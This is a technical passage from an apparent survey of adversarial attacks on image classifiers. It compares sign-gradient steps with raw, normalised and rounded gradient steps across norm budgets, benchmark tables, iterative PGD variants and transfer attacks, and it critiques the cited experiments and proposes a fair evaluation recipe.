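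The relative strength of the two steps changes sharply on misclassified pictures. These pictures may lie closer to the boundary, but that would help both steps. On a misclassified picture, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so $1 - p_y$ is at least one half and the gradient keeps most of its length. The experiment doesn't isolate confidence from the other differences between the two groups, but the result is what the formula predicts.

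### Rescaled scores and vanishing gradients

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not change any predicted class but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In the two-class example with a lead of 3, multiplying the scores by 10 makes the gradient about 50 billion times smaller. In exact arithmetic, the sign step and the L2 gradient step would not change.

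If the gradient rounds to zero, neither the sign step nor the L2 step has a direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this problem on a CIFAR-10 network with an attack that takes 100 sign steps. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the scores by a constant before computing the loss, the same attack found many more errors.

Ordinary networks have this problem too. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained a small CIFAR-10 network without a penalty on large weights and found that many of the images that survived a sign step had a loss below $10^{-8}$. Large weights widen the gaps between class scores, which drives the loss towards zero without making the network more robust.

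Their remedy was to attack the images that were still classified correctly again, stepping towards the second most likely class, for which the loss is large. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, this reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a single sign step from 28.7% to 9.9%, and a larger network's accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet from 19.8% to 3.4%. Part of the improvement may come from a second attempt in a new direction. In a separate test, the remedy lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on a network without regularisation, but by 4.5 points on the same design with weight decay, which keeps weights small. This difference supports the explanation based on large weights.

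Normalising or projecting a nonzero gradient makes the size of each step independent of the size of the gradient. In *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attack programs, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all of the top-ranked attacks do one or the other.

### What the equal-constant results establish

The experiments do show that an attacker can cause errors, sometimes a great many, without taking signs. This was not new, because Rozsa and colleagues had already attacked networks with the unnormalised gradient in 2016. They searched for the smallest successful step, so the choice of constant did not matter.

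The near-tie on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about which step has the better direction. Both steps leave about 3% accuracy at a constant of 0.10, and larger constants don't reduce it further. A full sign step of this size has an L2 norm of 5.5, eleven times the usual L2 budget for the dataset. At 0.05, the smallest constant in the source table, the sign step was still slightly ahead, leaving 1.9% accuracy compared with 4.0% for the L2 step.

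Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that ResNet-18 is more vulnerable than AlexNet, because an unnormalised step with a constant of 0.15 lowers ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 81 points and AlexNet's by only 31. But the step may have been longer on ResNet-18. Under a sign step of 0.05, which has the same L-infinity norm on both networks, ResNet-18 keeps 1.9% accuracy and AlexNet 0.2%.

Their main argument for dropping the sign is that the changes become invisible. Their evidence is randomly chosen pictures of digits and clothing, and a remark that colour pictures behave similarly. They did not measure the perturbations or how well people can notice them. A smaller perturbation is usually harder to see whatever its direction, so these pictures can't show that removing the sign is what hides the change.

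A fair test would compare how visible the perturbations are when both attacks reduce accuracy by the same amount. On Fashion-MNIST, an unnormalised step with a constant of 0.9 reduces AlexNet's accuracy to 24.2%. The sign step reduces it to 36.3% at a size of 0.05 and 11.3% at 0.10, so the comparable sign step has a size between 0.05 and 0.10, not 0.9.

The claim may still be right. Agarwal and colleagues show that a digit is recognisable in a picture of its gradient, while a picture of the gradient's signs looks like noise. Changes concentrated along a pen stroke are plausibly harder to notice than speckles on a blank background. Rozsa and colleagues' similarity scores also suggest this.

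### The standard budgets are different sizes

Comparing attacks at their usual benchmark budgets causes a milder version of the same problem. On CIFAR-10, a sign step of 8/255 has an L2 norm of up to $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, while the usual L2 budget is 0.5. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, a sign step of 4/255 reaches about 6.1, while a common L2 budget is 3.0.

Neither CIFAR-10 budget allows every perturbation that the other allows. The L-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which an L2 budget of 0.5 rules out. The L2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

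To first order, the sign step gains $A\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2$, where $A$ is the alignment, and the L2 gradient step gains $c\|g\|_2$, so the sign step gains more whenever $A$ exceeds $c/(\varepsilon\sqrt{d})$. The last column below assumes $A = 0.80$, the value for Gaussian derivatives.

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | L2 norm of a full sign step | L2 budget | Alignment at which the gains are equal | Sign step's gain relative to the L2 gradient step's |
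|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 0.49 | 1.6 |

At equal L2 norm, every entry in the last column would be 0.80. The sign step's larger L2 budget more than makes up for its less efficient direction unless the gradient is highly concentrated. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, the L2 gradient step gains more only if the effective number of pixel values in the gradient is below $(c/\varepsilon)^2 \approx 254$ out of 3,072.

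The second row is there because the usual L2 budget is a convention that not everyone follows. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) uses an L2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and describes that value as common. Using 1 instead of the usual budget doubles the L2 gradient step's first-order gain.

### Why benchmark tables cannot rank the attacks

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifier keeps 73.71% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the best at an L2 budget of 0.5 keeps 84.97%. This difference doesn't show that L-infinity attacks are stronger, because both the budgets and the classifiers differ.

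The problem remains when the same training method appears in both tables. A large network from Wang's group scores 70.69% in the L-infinity table and 84.97% in the L2 table, and a ResNet-50 from Engstrom's group scores 49.25% and 69.24%. Each pair shares a design but differs in clean accuracy, so the networks were trained separately. The only classifier that is clearly the same in both tables is the undefended one, which scores 0.00% in each. Those scores can't rank the attacks either, because the classifier gets every image wrong under both.

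The benchmark scores also come mainly from AutoAttack, which takes many steps, so they would not be a comparison of single steps even if the budgets matched. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues list only the L-infinity budget of 4/255, so there is no L2 table for comparison.

Scores that avoid a fixed budget can also mislead. Cinà and colleagues rate an attack by how close its curve of accuracy against budget comes to the best curve obtained by combining all the attacks they tested in that norm. On CIFAR-10, single-step sign attacks score 62.9% and single-step L2 attacks score 37.9%. The sign step therefore comes closer to the best L-infinity curve than the L2 gradient step does to the best L2 curve, but the scores do not measure which step would cause more errors at equal norm.

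### Classifiers trained for one norm

The choice of classifier alone can reverse the ranking. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained MNIST networks against attacks in one norm and tested each network against attacks in all three norms. They ran several attacks per norm on 1,000 digits. The table gives the networks' accuracy under these attacks, in percent.

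| Training | L-infinity budget of 0.3 | L2 budget of 2 | L1 budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| Against L2 attacks | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| Against L1 attacks | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 |

L2 attacks look much stronger than L-infinity attacks when tested only on the network trained against L-infinity attacks, but weaker when tested only on the network trained against L2 attacks.

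The budget sizes partly explain this. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 allows an L2 norm up to 8.4, more than four times what the L2-trained network learned to resist. In the other direction, an L2 budget of 2 can change 11 pixels by 0.6 each, twice the limit the L-infinity-trained network learned to resist.

Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial two-class problem in which one feature is strongly informative and many others are weakly informative. A small L-infinity perturbation can shift all the weak features at once, while an L1 perturbation can flip the strong one. At the budgets they choose, no classifier averages better than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. The theorem covers L-infinity paired with L1, not with L2, and real images are less extreme than this problem. On CIFAR-10, their L1-trained network kept 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks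 and 53.4% under L-infinity attacks of 4/255.

An L2 gradient step could also look weak on the L-infinity-trained MNIST network because the network's first layer learned filters that output zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold of about $\varepsilon$. An L2 attack could push a black pixel past that threshold, but below it the filter's derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that doing so would help. Gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks left this network with high accuracy, while attacks that used only its decisions broke it. The 11.3% figure counts a digit as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded. A single L2 gradient step on such a network would mostly measure how well the thresholds keep useful directions out of the gradient.

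### A recipe for a fair comparison

1. Choose the norm that describes the attacker's real limit, and scale both steps to the same budget in it. For L2, compare $c \cdot g/\|g\|_2$ with $c \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of non-zero derivatives. For L-infinity, compare $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$ with $\varepsilon \cdot g/\max_i |g_i|$.
2. Clip the pictures to the valid range and measure the norms again. If clipping has shortened an L2 step, restore its length before testing, and report the norms that the attacks actually used.
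3. Use the same network, pictures, loss and number of gradient computations. Keep the code the same where possible: Cinà and colleagues found that one L1 attack's score fell from 90.9% to about 26% in a different software library, which restarted the attack five times instead of once and so used up its computation early.
4. Count the pictures whose gradient is zero or nearly so. If there are many, divide the scores by a constant or aim at the second most likely class, and do the same for both attacks.
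5. Report accuracy over a range of budgets, from those that cause few errors to those that cause many. A single budget can be misleading even within one norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that moving away from RobustBench's L2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

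## Repeated steps under an L-infinity budget

Under an L-infinity budget, the sign step has the largest first-order gain of any single step, so ignoring the sizes of the derivatives does not reduce that gain. This argument does not apply to attacks with many steps, where the attacker takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The distance each pixel moves then affects the gradients computed next.

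### Three update rules

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared PGD with sign steps to two attacks that keep the sizes of the derivatives. Let $\delta_t$ be the perturbation after $t$ steps, $g(x + \delta_t)$ the gradient there and $\alpha$ the step size, and let "clip" limit each pixel's total change to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. The first two rules are

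$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g(x+\delta_t))\big) \ \text{ (sign)}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,g(x+\delta_t)\big) \ \text{ (raw)}.$$

The third is their own proposal, which they call raw gradient descent. It keeps a running total $u_t$ that may exceed the budget, and clips it only to compute the gradient and to produce the final picture:

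$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha\,g(x+\delta_t), \qquad \delta_t = \mathrm{clip}(u_t).$$

They keep a running total because clipping after every step discards information about size. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and three raw steps would change one pixel by 0.05, 0.05 and −0.02, and another by 0.03, 0 and −0.02. With clipping after each step, both pixels reach 0.03, stay there and then fall to 0.01, although the first had much larger derivatives. The running totals are 0.08 and 0.01, so using them keeps the first pixel at the 0.03 limit and only the second falls to 0.01.

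Optimisation researchers call this scheme lazy projection. Its drawback is that a pixel can be slow to respond when its derivative changes sign. If the first pixel's derivative changed sign for good, the attack would have to cancel the excess of 0.05 before the pixel moved.

The step size matters as much as the rule, and raw gradient steps can lead early simply because the sign steps are short. In the earlier four-pixel example, with $g = (3, 1, 1, 1)$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an exactly linear loss, sign steps of 0.025 raise the loss by 0.15 each and reach the best corner, with a gain of 0.6, after four steps. Raw steps with $\alpha = 1/30$ lead from the start, with total gains of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 after one, two and three steps, and reach the corner one step earlier. A single sign step of 0.1 also reaches that corner.

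### Seven steps on one network

Yang and colleagues tested the three rules on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. They chose each rule's step size by grid search. The table gives accuracy and the share of pixel values at the limit, both in percent.

| Steps | Accuracy, sign | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, unclipped | At limit, sign | At limit, raw | At limit, unclipped |
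|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.51 | 58.74 | 55.65 | 31.7 | 24.2 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 52.80 | 50.36 | 47.58 | 52.5 | 39.6 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 46.74 | 46.70 | 45.14 | 74.5 | 47.8 | 60.1 |
| 4 | 44.89 | 45.58 | 43.97 | 78.1 | 52.2 | 64.3 |
| 5 | 43.84 | 44.98 | 43.40 | 83.2 | 55.3 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 43.19 | 44.54 | 42.88 | 86.9 | 59.1 | 70.6 |

Raw gradients do better than the sign for the first three steps, though by only 0.04 percentage points at the third. After seven steps they do worse by 1.35 points. The unclipped version is ahead at every step, but it finishes only 0.31 points above the sign, a difference of about 31 of the 10,000 test images.

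The large early differences are weak evidence about the effect of the sign itself. The raw and unclipped attacks both start at the original picture, where there is nothing yet to clip, so their first steps would be identical if their constants were equal. The 3.1-point difference between them after one step therefore comes entirely from the constants.

The sign attack starts at a random point in the cube, and its first step changes each value by an average of 0.0167, about half the budget of 0.0314. This is much weaker than a full sign step from the original picture. The starting point makes little difference after seven steps, when a random start and a start at the original picture give accuracies within 0.2 points of each other for all three rules.

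### Does a larger change mean a larger gain?

Yang and colleagues explain the sign's advantage over raw gradients by how much it changes the picture. Sign steps move small-derivative pixels as fast as the others, so 86.9% of values reach the limit in seven steps, compared with 59.1% for raw steps. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, output weights $w_1$, first-layer weights $W_2$ and a squared-error loss. Writing $L_t$ for the loss after $t$ steps, they prove that

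$$L_{t+1} - L_t \le \tfrac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\, |w_1|^\top |W_2|\, |\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \left(\sqrt{L_{t+1}} + \sqrt{L_t}\right),$$

where the bars take absolute values entry by entry. From this they conclude that a larger change in the perturbation produces a larger gain.

The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it only bounds the gain from above. It shows that a very small change cannot raise the loss much, but a large change can satisfy the same bound and raise the loss only slightly, or even lower it. The proof bounds the absolute difference between the two losses, so the same expression also limits how far the loss can fall. For example, the random signs that Goodfellow and colleagues used as a control make a large change but produce no first-order gain on average.

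The paper's measurements also count against the explanation. The main text says sign steps make the larger changes late in the attack, but an appendix shows the reverse from the fourth step on. In the seventh step, the average change is 0.0048 for raw gradients, 0.0032 for the sign and 0.0017 for the unclipped version. The unclipped version, which is the strongest attack, therefore makes the smallest changes, and raw gradients fall behind in the steps where they change pixels the most.

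The share of pixels at the limit is a better measure, since the best perturbation on a linear loss puts every pixel at the limit. But a pixel with a tiny derivative adds almost nothing to the loss by reaching it, which may be why the unclipped version can do better with only 70.6% of values at the limit.

Another possible cause is that the two attacks without the sign do not normalise the gradient. They multiply it by the same constant for every picture, so they take very short steps on pictures that the network classifies confidently, as in the single-step test by Agarwal and colleagues. Yang and colleagues noticed that many values stayed near zero under raw steps, and some of these may belong to such pictures. They did not include a version that divided each gradient by its norm, which would separate the two effects.

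### Other networks and larger budgets

Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison on 19 combinations of defended network and budget. The unclipped version reduced accuracy more than the sign version in 17 of them and tied in the other two. The median difference was about a third of a percentage point, and the largest was 1.15 percentage points.

Raw gradients with clipping beat the sign step on four of the 19. The table shows these four and three others for comparison. Accuracies are in percent.

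| Dataset and budget | Network | Sign | Raw | Unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28 | 52.64 | 53.98 | 52.56 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ResNet-18 (Engstrom's group) | 14.19 | 19.11 | 13.37 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | WideResNet-28 | 21.10 | 20.72 | 20.61 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | WideResNet-34 | 16.37 | 16.16 | 15.94 |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 14.45 | 14.40 | 14.20 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 29.00 | 28.56 | 27.85 |
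| ImageNet, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 11.77 | 12.31 | 11.03 |

One of the four wins, on the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, is smaller than the variation between runs. The other three are small but clear, so taking the sign is not necessary for a strong attack, even with clipping after every step.

The choice of rule matters more when the budget is large. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from Engstrom's group, raw gradients trail the sign by 1.3 points at 8/255 and by 4.9 points at 16/255. Seven steps may be too few to explore the larger cube. When Yang and colleagues ran 5, 10 and 20 steps at 16/255 on their original ResNet-18, the gap between the sign and the unclipped version narrowed as the number of steps increased.

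They also used the unclipped attack for adversarial training, where it had a much larger effect. In six settings, it raised accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack by 1.7 to 16.8 points compared with training on sign steps. A third-of-a-point difference in attack strength seems too small to explain these gains, most of which came with five-step training. Part of the gain was a trade-off with accuracy on clean images. The ResNet trained with five unclipped steps gained 15.4 points under attack but lost 8.1 on clean images. The sign attack used in training may also have had a poorly chosen step size. Testing several step sizes could settle this.

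### Rounding the gradient instead

Liu and Tsang round the gradient's entries to whole numbers, which keeps more information about their sizes than the sign does but less than the full gradient. The largest entry always becomes $b$, so steps are not shorter for images the model classifies confidently. The attack adds $\alpha$ times the rounded gradient and clips after every step. Setting $b = 1$ gives the sign step.

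The table compares the two attacks on adversarially trained networks. The rounded attack uses $b = 1000$, except on Fashion-MNIST, where it uses 500.

| Dataset and budget | Steps | Accuracy under sign steps (%) | Accuracy under rounded steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 20 | 94.26 | 88.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 20 | 75.27 | 72.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | 47.30 | 46.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10 | 28.98 | 24.91 |
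| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 | 45.31 | 45.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 100 | 14.02 | 13.87 |

Rounding helps a lot when the attack takes few steps. By 40 steps, the two attacks do about equally well on CIFAR-10. After 100 steps at 8/255, the coarser roundings, with $b$ between 100 and 500, are within 0.02 points of the sign step.

The 5.4-point lead on MNIST probably comes more from step length than from size information. Liu and Tsang give a step size of 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. If they used it here, 20 sign steps could move a pixel by at most 0.2, but after a random start a pixel may have to move from −0.3 to 0.3, which takes 60 steps. In the rounded attack, an entry of 60 or more moves a pixel that far in one step. No entry is smaller than 1, so before clipping every pixel moves at least as far as it would with a sign step.

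The sign attack needed about 60 steps to match the rounded attack's result after 20, as expected if the sign attack were limited by how far it could move. The CIFAR-10 results also fit this explanation, since the rounded attack's ten-step lead is larger under the wider budget. A fair test would have given the 20-step sign attack longer steps.

A small difference remained in longer runs. On an MNIST network from Mądry's group, average accuracy after 200 steps was 92.79% with signs and 92.33% with rounding at $b = 200$. On Fashion-MNIST after 100 steps, the figures were 71.21% and 70.75%. Distance can't explain these gaps of about half a percentage point, but a better step size for the sign attack might close them.

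With very fine rounding ($b$ above 1000), the attack does well in the first steps but then levels off, sometimes at a higher classifier accuracy than the sign attack reaches. This is probably because each step moves the pixels with large derivatives from one limit to the other, so they never settle.

### Fixed steps and cycles

Sign steps of fixed size also overshoot a pixel's best value. As the pixel approaches that value, its derivative shrinks towards zero, and a raw gradient step shrinks with it. A sign step stays the same length until the derivative is exactly zero, so the pixel keeps moving back and forth past its best value.

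Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that when a sign attack fails, the perturbation often returns exactly to a point it has already visited. The gradient there is the same as before, so the attack repeats the cycle for as long as it runs.

In one CIFAR-10 example, the perturbation alternates between two points, and the cosine between successive sign vectors settles near 0.7. Since no derivative was zero, this means that about 15% of the signs flip at every step, or roughly 460 of the 3,072 values. Those values keep moving back and forth while the rest stay fixed.

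*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that after only a few steps, gradients inside a network become very similar from one step to the next. Both observations can hold because a derivative close to zero can change sign without altering the gradient much. When that happens, the sign step still moves the pixel by the full step size, but in the opposite direction.

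*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes the sign as a rule for choosing step sizes. Since $\mathrm{sign}(g_i) = g_i / \sqrt{g_i^2}$, a sign step is a raw step in which each pixel has its own step size, set by its current derivative alone. The paper notes that this rule can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. Replacing $g_i^2$ with the average of all the squared derivatives so far gives AdaGrad, an established training method that does converge on such problems.

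Suppose a pixel's derivative is 3, 2 and 0.1 over three steps. In the third step, the sign rule still moves the pixel by the full step size. AdaGrad multiplies the step size by $0.1 / \sqrt{(9 + 4 + 0.01)/3} \approx 0.05$, so the pixel moves less as it nears its best value.

In practice, cycling often weakens the attack only slightly. Doldo and colleagues ran 1,000 sign steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ against five defended ImageNet networks, and on four of them the accuracy was within one percentage point of RobustBench's figure, which comes from a set of attacks that takes much more compute. The gaps reached 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. RobustBench's attacks differ from plain PGD in several ways, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the sign.

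On every network tested, half of the successful attacks took three steps or fewer. On four of the ImageNet networks, failed attacks entered a cycle after 80 to 100 steps on average, so the remaining 900 steps could not have helped.

### When sign steps suit the loss surface

Whether repeated sign steps climb faster than gradient steps depends on curvature as well as on alignment. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* compares the improvement that each method guarantees per step when its step size suits the curvature. For an attacker climbing the loss, the guarantees are

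$$\frac{\|g\|_1^2}{2L_\infty} \ \text{ (sign)}, \qquad \frac{\|g\|_2^2}{2L_2} \ \text{ (gradient)}.$$

Each constant measures how fast the gradient can change. $L_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix $H$ anywhere on the surface. $L_\infty$ is the largest value of $\|Hv\|_1$ over all vectors $v$ whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. The ratio of the two guarantees is

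$$\frac{\text{sign}}{\text{gradient}} = A^2 \, \frac{d\,L_2}{L_\infty},$$

where $A$ is the alignment. $L_\infty$ always lies between $L_2$ and $d L_2$, so either method can win.

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, the alignment is 0.80, and $H$ has one eigenvalue of 100 and all others equal to 1. If $H$ is diagonal, the strong curvature affects a single pixel value, so $L_\infty = 100 + 3{,}071 = 3{,}171$ and the sign step's guarantee is 62 times the gradient step's. If the strongly curved direction is spread evenly over all the pixel values, $L_\infty$ rises to 307,200 and the ratio falls to 0.64, so the gradient step has the larger guarantee.

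Sign steps generally do well when the gradient is dense, a few eigenvalues are much larger than the average, and the strongly curved directions lie close to coordinate axes. In experiments on artificial quadratic surfaces, gradient descent easily outperformed sign descent when the curvature was fairly even and the surface was rotated away from the axes, but sign descent did better when a direction with a large eigenvalue lay close to an axis.

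Applying this analysis to attacks takes some caution because it has no budget and so no clipping. Its evidence that neural networks have suitable curvature also comes from the loss as a function of the weights, whereas an attacker changes the pixels. Convolutional filters combine neighbouring pixels, so many strongly curved directions might span several pixels, which would be a disadvantage for the sign step.

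The sign step in the analysis also differs from the one in PGD. The length of the analyzed step is proportional to $\|g\|_1$, so the step shrinks near a maximum and can converge with a constant step-size setting. PGD's step has a fixed length, so it doesn't shrink and can cycle instead of converging.

### Does the sign matter once steps are many?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) write in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that attacks work with or without taking the sign of the gradient, and that the choice matters little in high dimensions. They cite Adam, a leading method for training networks, which reduces to sign steps without its averaging over past gradients.

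The comparison with Adam has some experimental support. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* tested versions of Adam that shuffled or averaged the factors used to scale each weight's step. Small networks for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 trained about as well as before, so Adam's performance appears to depend mostly on the signs. But training has no L-infinity budget. High dimension alone also doesn't make the sign step harmless, since the lowest possible alignment between the sign vector and the gradient falls as the number of pixels grows.

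Attack results are better evidence, and they mostly agree with the textbook. Auto-PGD is an attack that uses sign steps with momentum and an adaptive step size. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack with their own unclipped steps. Across 11 combinations of network and budget, the modified attack led the original by 0.6 to 3.0 points after two steps and by 0 to 0.33 points after 100 steps.

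Step-size rules can matter far more than that. Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with fixed-size sign steps on seven CIFAR networks, and the fixed steps did better on five, by about 11 points on three of them. Croce and Hein, who designed Auto-PGD, had found it stronger than fixed steps. Both attacks use signs, so the sign cannot explain the disagreement, which may come from the software or the settings.

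Some iterative attacks do not use the sign. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes FMN, which steps along $g/\|g\|_2$ and adjusts the budget as it goes to find the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. In their review of earlier work, Doldo and colleagues write that attacks without the sign often perform about as well as PGD when given enough steps.

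The textbook's answer is therefore about right for long, well-tuned attacks on the networks tested so far, where using only the sign makes the attack at most about half a point weaker. With fewer than about ten steps, or a large budget, keeping the sizes of the derivatives can help noticeably, though part of the reported benefit comes from comparing against sign steps that were too short.

Most recent work on stronger L-infinity attacks keeps the sign step and changes the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses a loss based on the gap between class probabilities. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps PGD's sign step and the cross-entropy loss, but rescales the scores so that the gap between the two largest has a chosen value. This limits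 the rounding errors that occur in the gradient when a network is confident. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack was stronger than PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

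## Attacks transferred to another classifier

An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier can compute a perturbation on a different one and hope that it fools both. The network that supplies the gradient is called the source, and the network under attack is the target. In 2016 Liu and colleagues tried a transfer attack on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its design, training data or list of labels. They submitted 100 pictures altered to fool VGG-16, and the service gave 57 of them labels unrelated to their content.

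Several later papers have argued that taking the sign makes attacks transfer less well. They reason that the sign step points in a different direction from the source's gradient, so it should also be a worse direction for attacking the target.

### What the attacker knows about the target

Let $g$ be the source's gradient and $g'$ the target's. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $g' \cdot \delta$, but the attacker knows only $g$. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value, so the overlap is small but larger than chance. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of L2 norm 35 along the source's gradient raises the target's loss as much, to first order, as a step of 0.7 along the target's own gradient.

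If the target's derivative for each pixel has the same sign as the source's on average, even if only weakly, the sign step still has the largest expected first-order gain under an L-infinity budget, for the same reason as on a single network. To first order, unreliable signs are a reason to avoid the sign step only under an L2 budget, where moving a pixel whose sign is unreliable leaves less of the budget for the others.

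### Single steps at similar L2 norm

Liu and colleagues made the L2 comparison with the same 100 pictures and large perturbations as in their white-box test. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the other four networks still classified correctly.

| Source | Sign step | L2 gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 22.3 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
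| VGG-16 | 19.0 | 14.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 38.0 | 21.5 |
| Average | 26.5 | 17.6 |

The sign step was weaker for 19 of the 20 pairs of source and target classifiers and tied on the other. The mismatch in norm seems too small to explain a nine-point gap.

The gap almost closed when they computed the gradient on four networks together and attacked the fifth. The fifth network kept 22.4% accuracy on average under the sign step and 20.6% under the L2 gradient step, at a smaller norm than before. They don't explain why. Combining networks may dilute the large derivatives peculiar to one of them, which would leave less for the L2 gradient step to exploit.

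The size of a perturbation affects transfer much more than these differences in direction do. When the perturbations in Liu and colleagues' 100-step attack had a root mean square deviation of under 2 grey levels, the other networks still classified 92% of the pictures correctly. At about 23 grey levels, they classified only 20% correctly. Any comparison of transfer rates therefore has to report the size of the perturbations, even if every attack respected the same L-infinity limit.

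### The argument for rescaled steps

Cheng and colleagues make the best-developed case against the sign. Their fixed-scale attack replaces each sign step with a step along the gradient of the same L2 norm:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\|\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\|_2}{\|g_t\|_2}\, g_t\right),$$

where $g_t$ is the source's gradient after $t$ steps and "clip" again limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$. They write the total rise in loss as a sum over the steps, each contributing the step's length times the gradient's length times the cosine between them. Before any pixel reaches its limit, the rescaled step has a cosine of 1. They measured cosines of about 0.6 for the sign step, so the rescaled step gains about 1.6 times as much. This alignment is well below the 0.80 of Gaussian derivatives.

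Clipping complicates the argument, but Cheng and colleagues conclude that the rescaled attack should still have the larger total because clipping distorts only some pixels, whereas the sign distorts all of them. They also neglect curvature and treat the gradient's length as equal along both paths. Their conclusion is wrong if the loss is exactly linear.

Their two-pixel example, with gradient $(0.5, 0.1)$, shows why. With a budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps of 1.6, each sign step moves both pixels by 1.6, while each rescaled step moves the first by 2.22 and the second by 0.44. After seven steps the rescaled attack leads, with a gain of 8.1 against 6.7. In the eighth step its first pixel reaches the limit, and after that only the second pixel adds to the gain. After ten steps the sign attack has reached the best corner with a gain of 9.6. The rescaled attack has gained 8.4 and would need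 37 steps in total to reach the same corner.

The sum also describes the source's loss, but the claim is about the target. Both attacks fooled the source on at least 99% of pictures in the experiments, so raising the source's loss further could hardly make it misclassify more of them. If the rescaled attack transfers better after ten steps, the reason must be that the gradient changes between steps, or that the two networks differ in which pixels matter.

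### Success rates on other networks

Cheng and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. They created attacks using each of four ordinary networks, then tested them on the other three, an ordinary DenseNet, and three networks defended by adversarial training.

They also tried a second version, the adaptive-scale attack, which can take a longer step. It ranks the 268,203 derivatives by absolute size and scales the gradient so that the $K$-th smallest moves its pixel value by exactly 1.6 levels. They set $K$ to 120,000 for ordinary targets, so about 55% of pixel values move further than a sign step would move them.

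The table gives average success rates in percent. The attacks in the momentum rows follow a running total of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone.

| Source and targets | Sign | Fixed scale | Adaptive scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, ordinary targets | 22.5 | 32.9 | 40.5 |
| Inception-v4, ordinary targets | 28.7 | 37.6 | 48.4 |
| ResNet-152, ordinary targets | 24.3 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
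| Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary targets | 35.1 | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| All four, ordinary targets | 27.7 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
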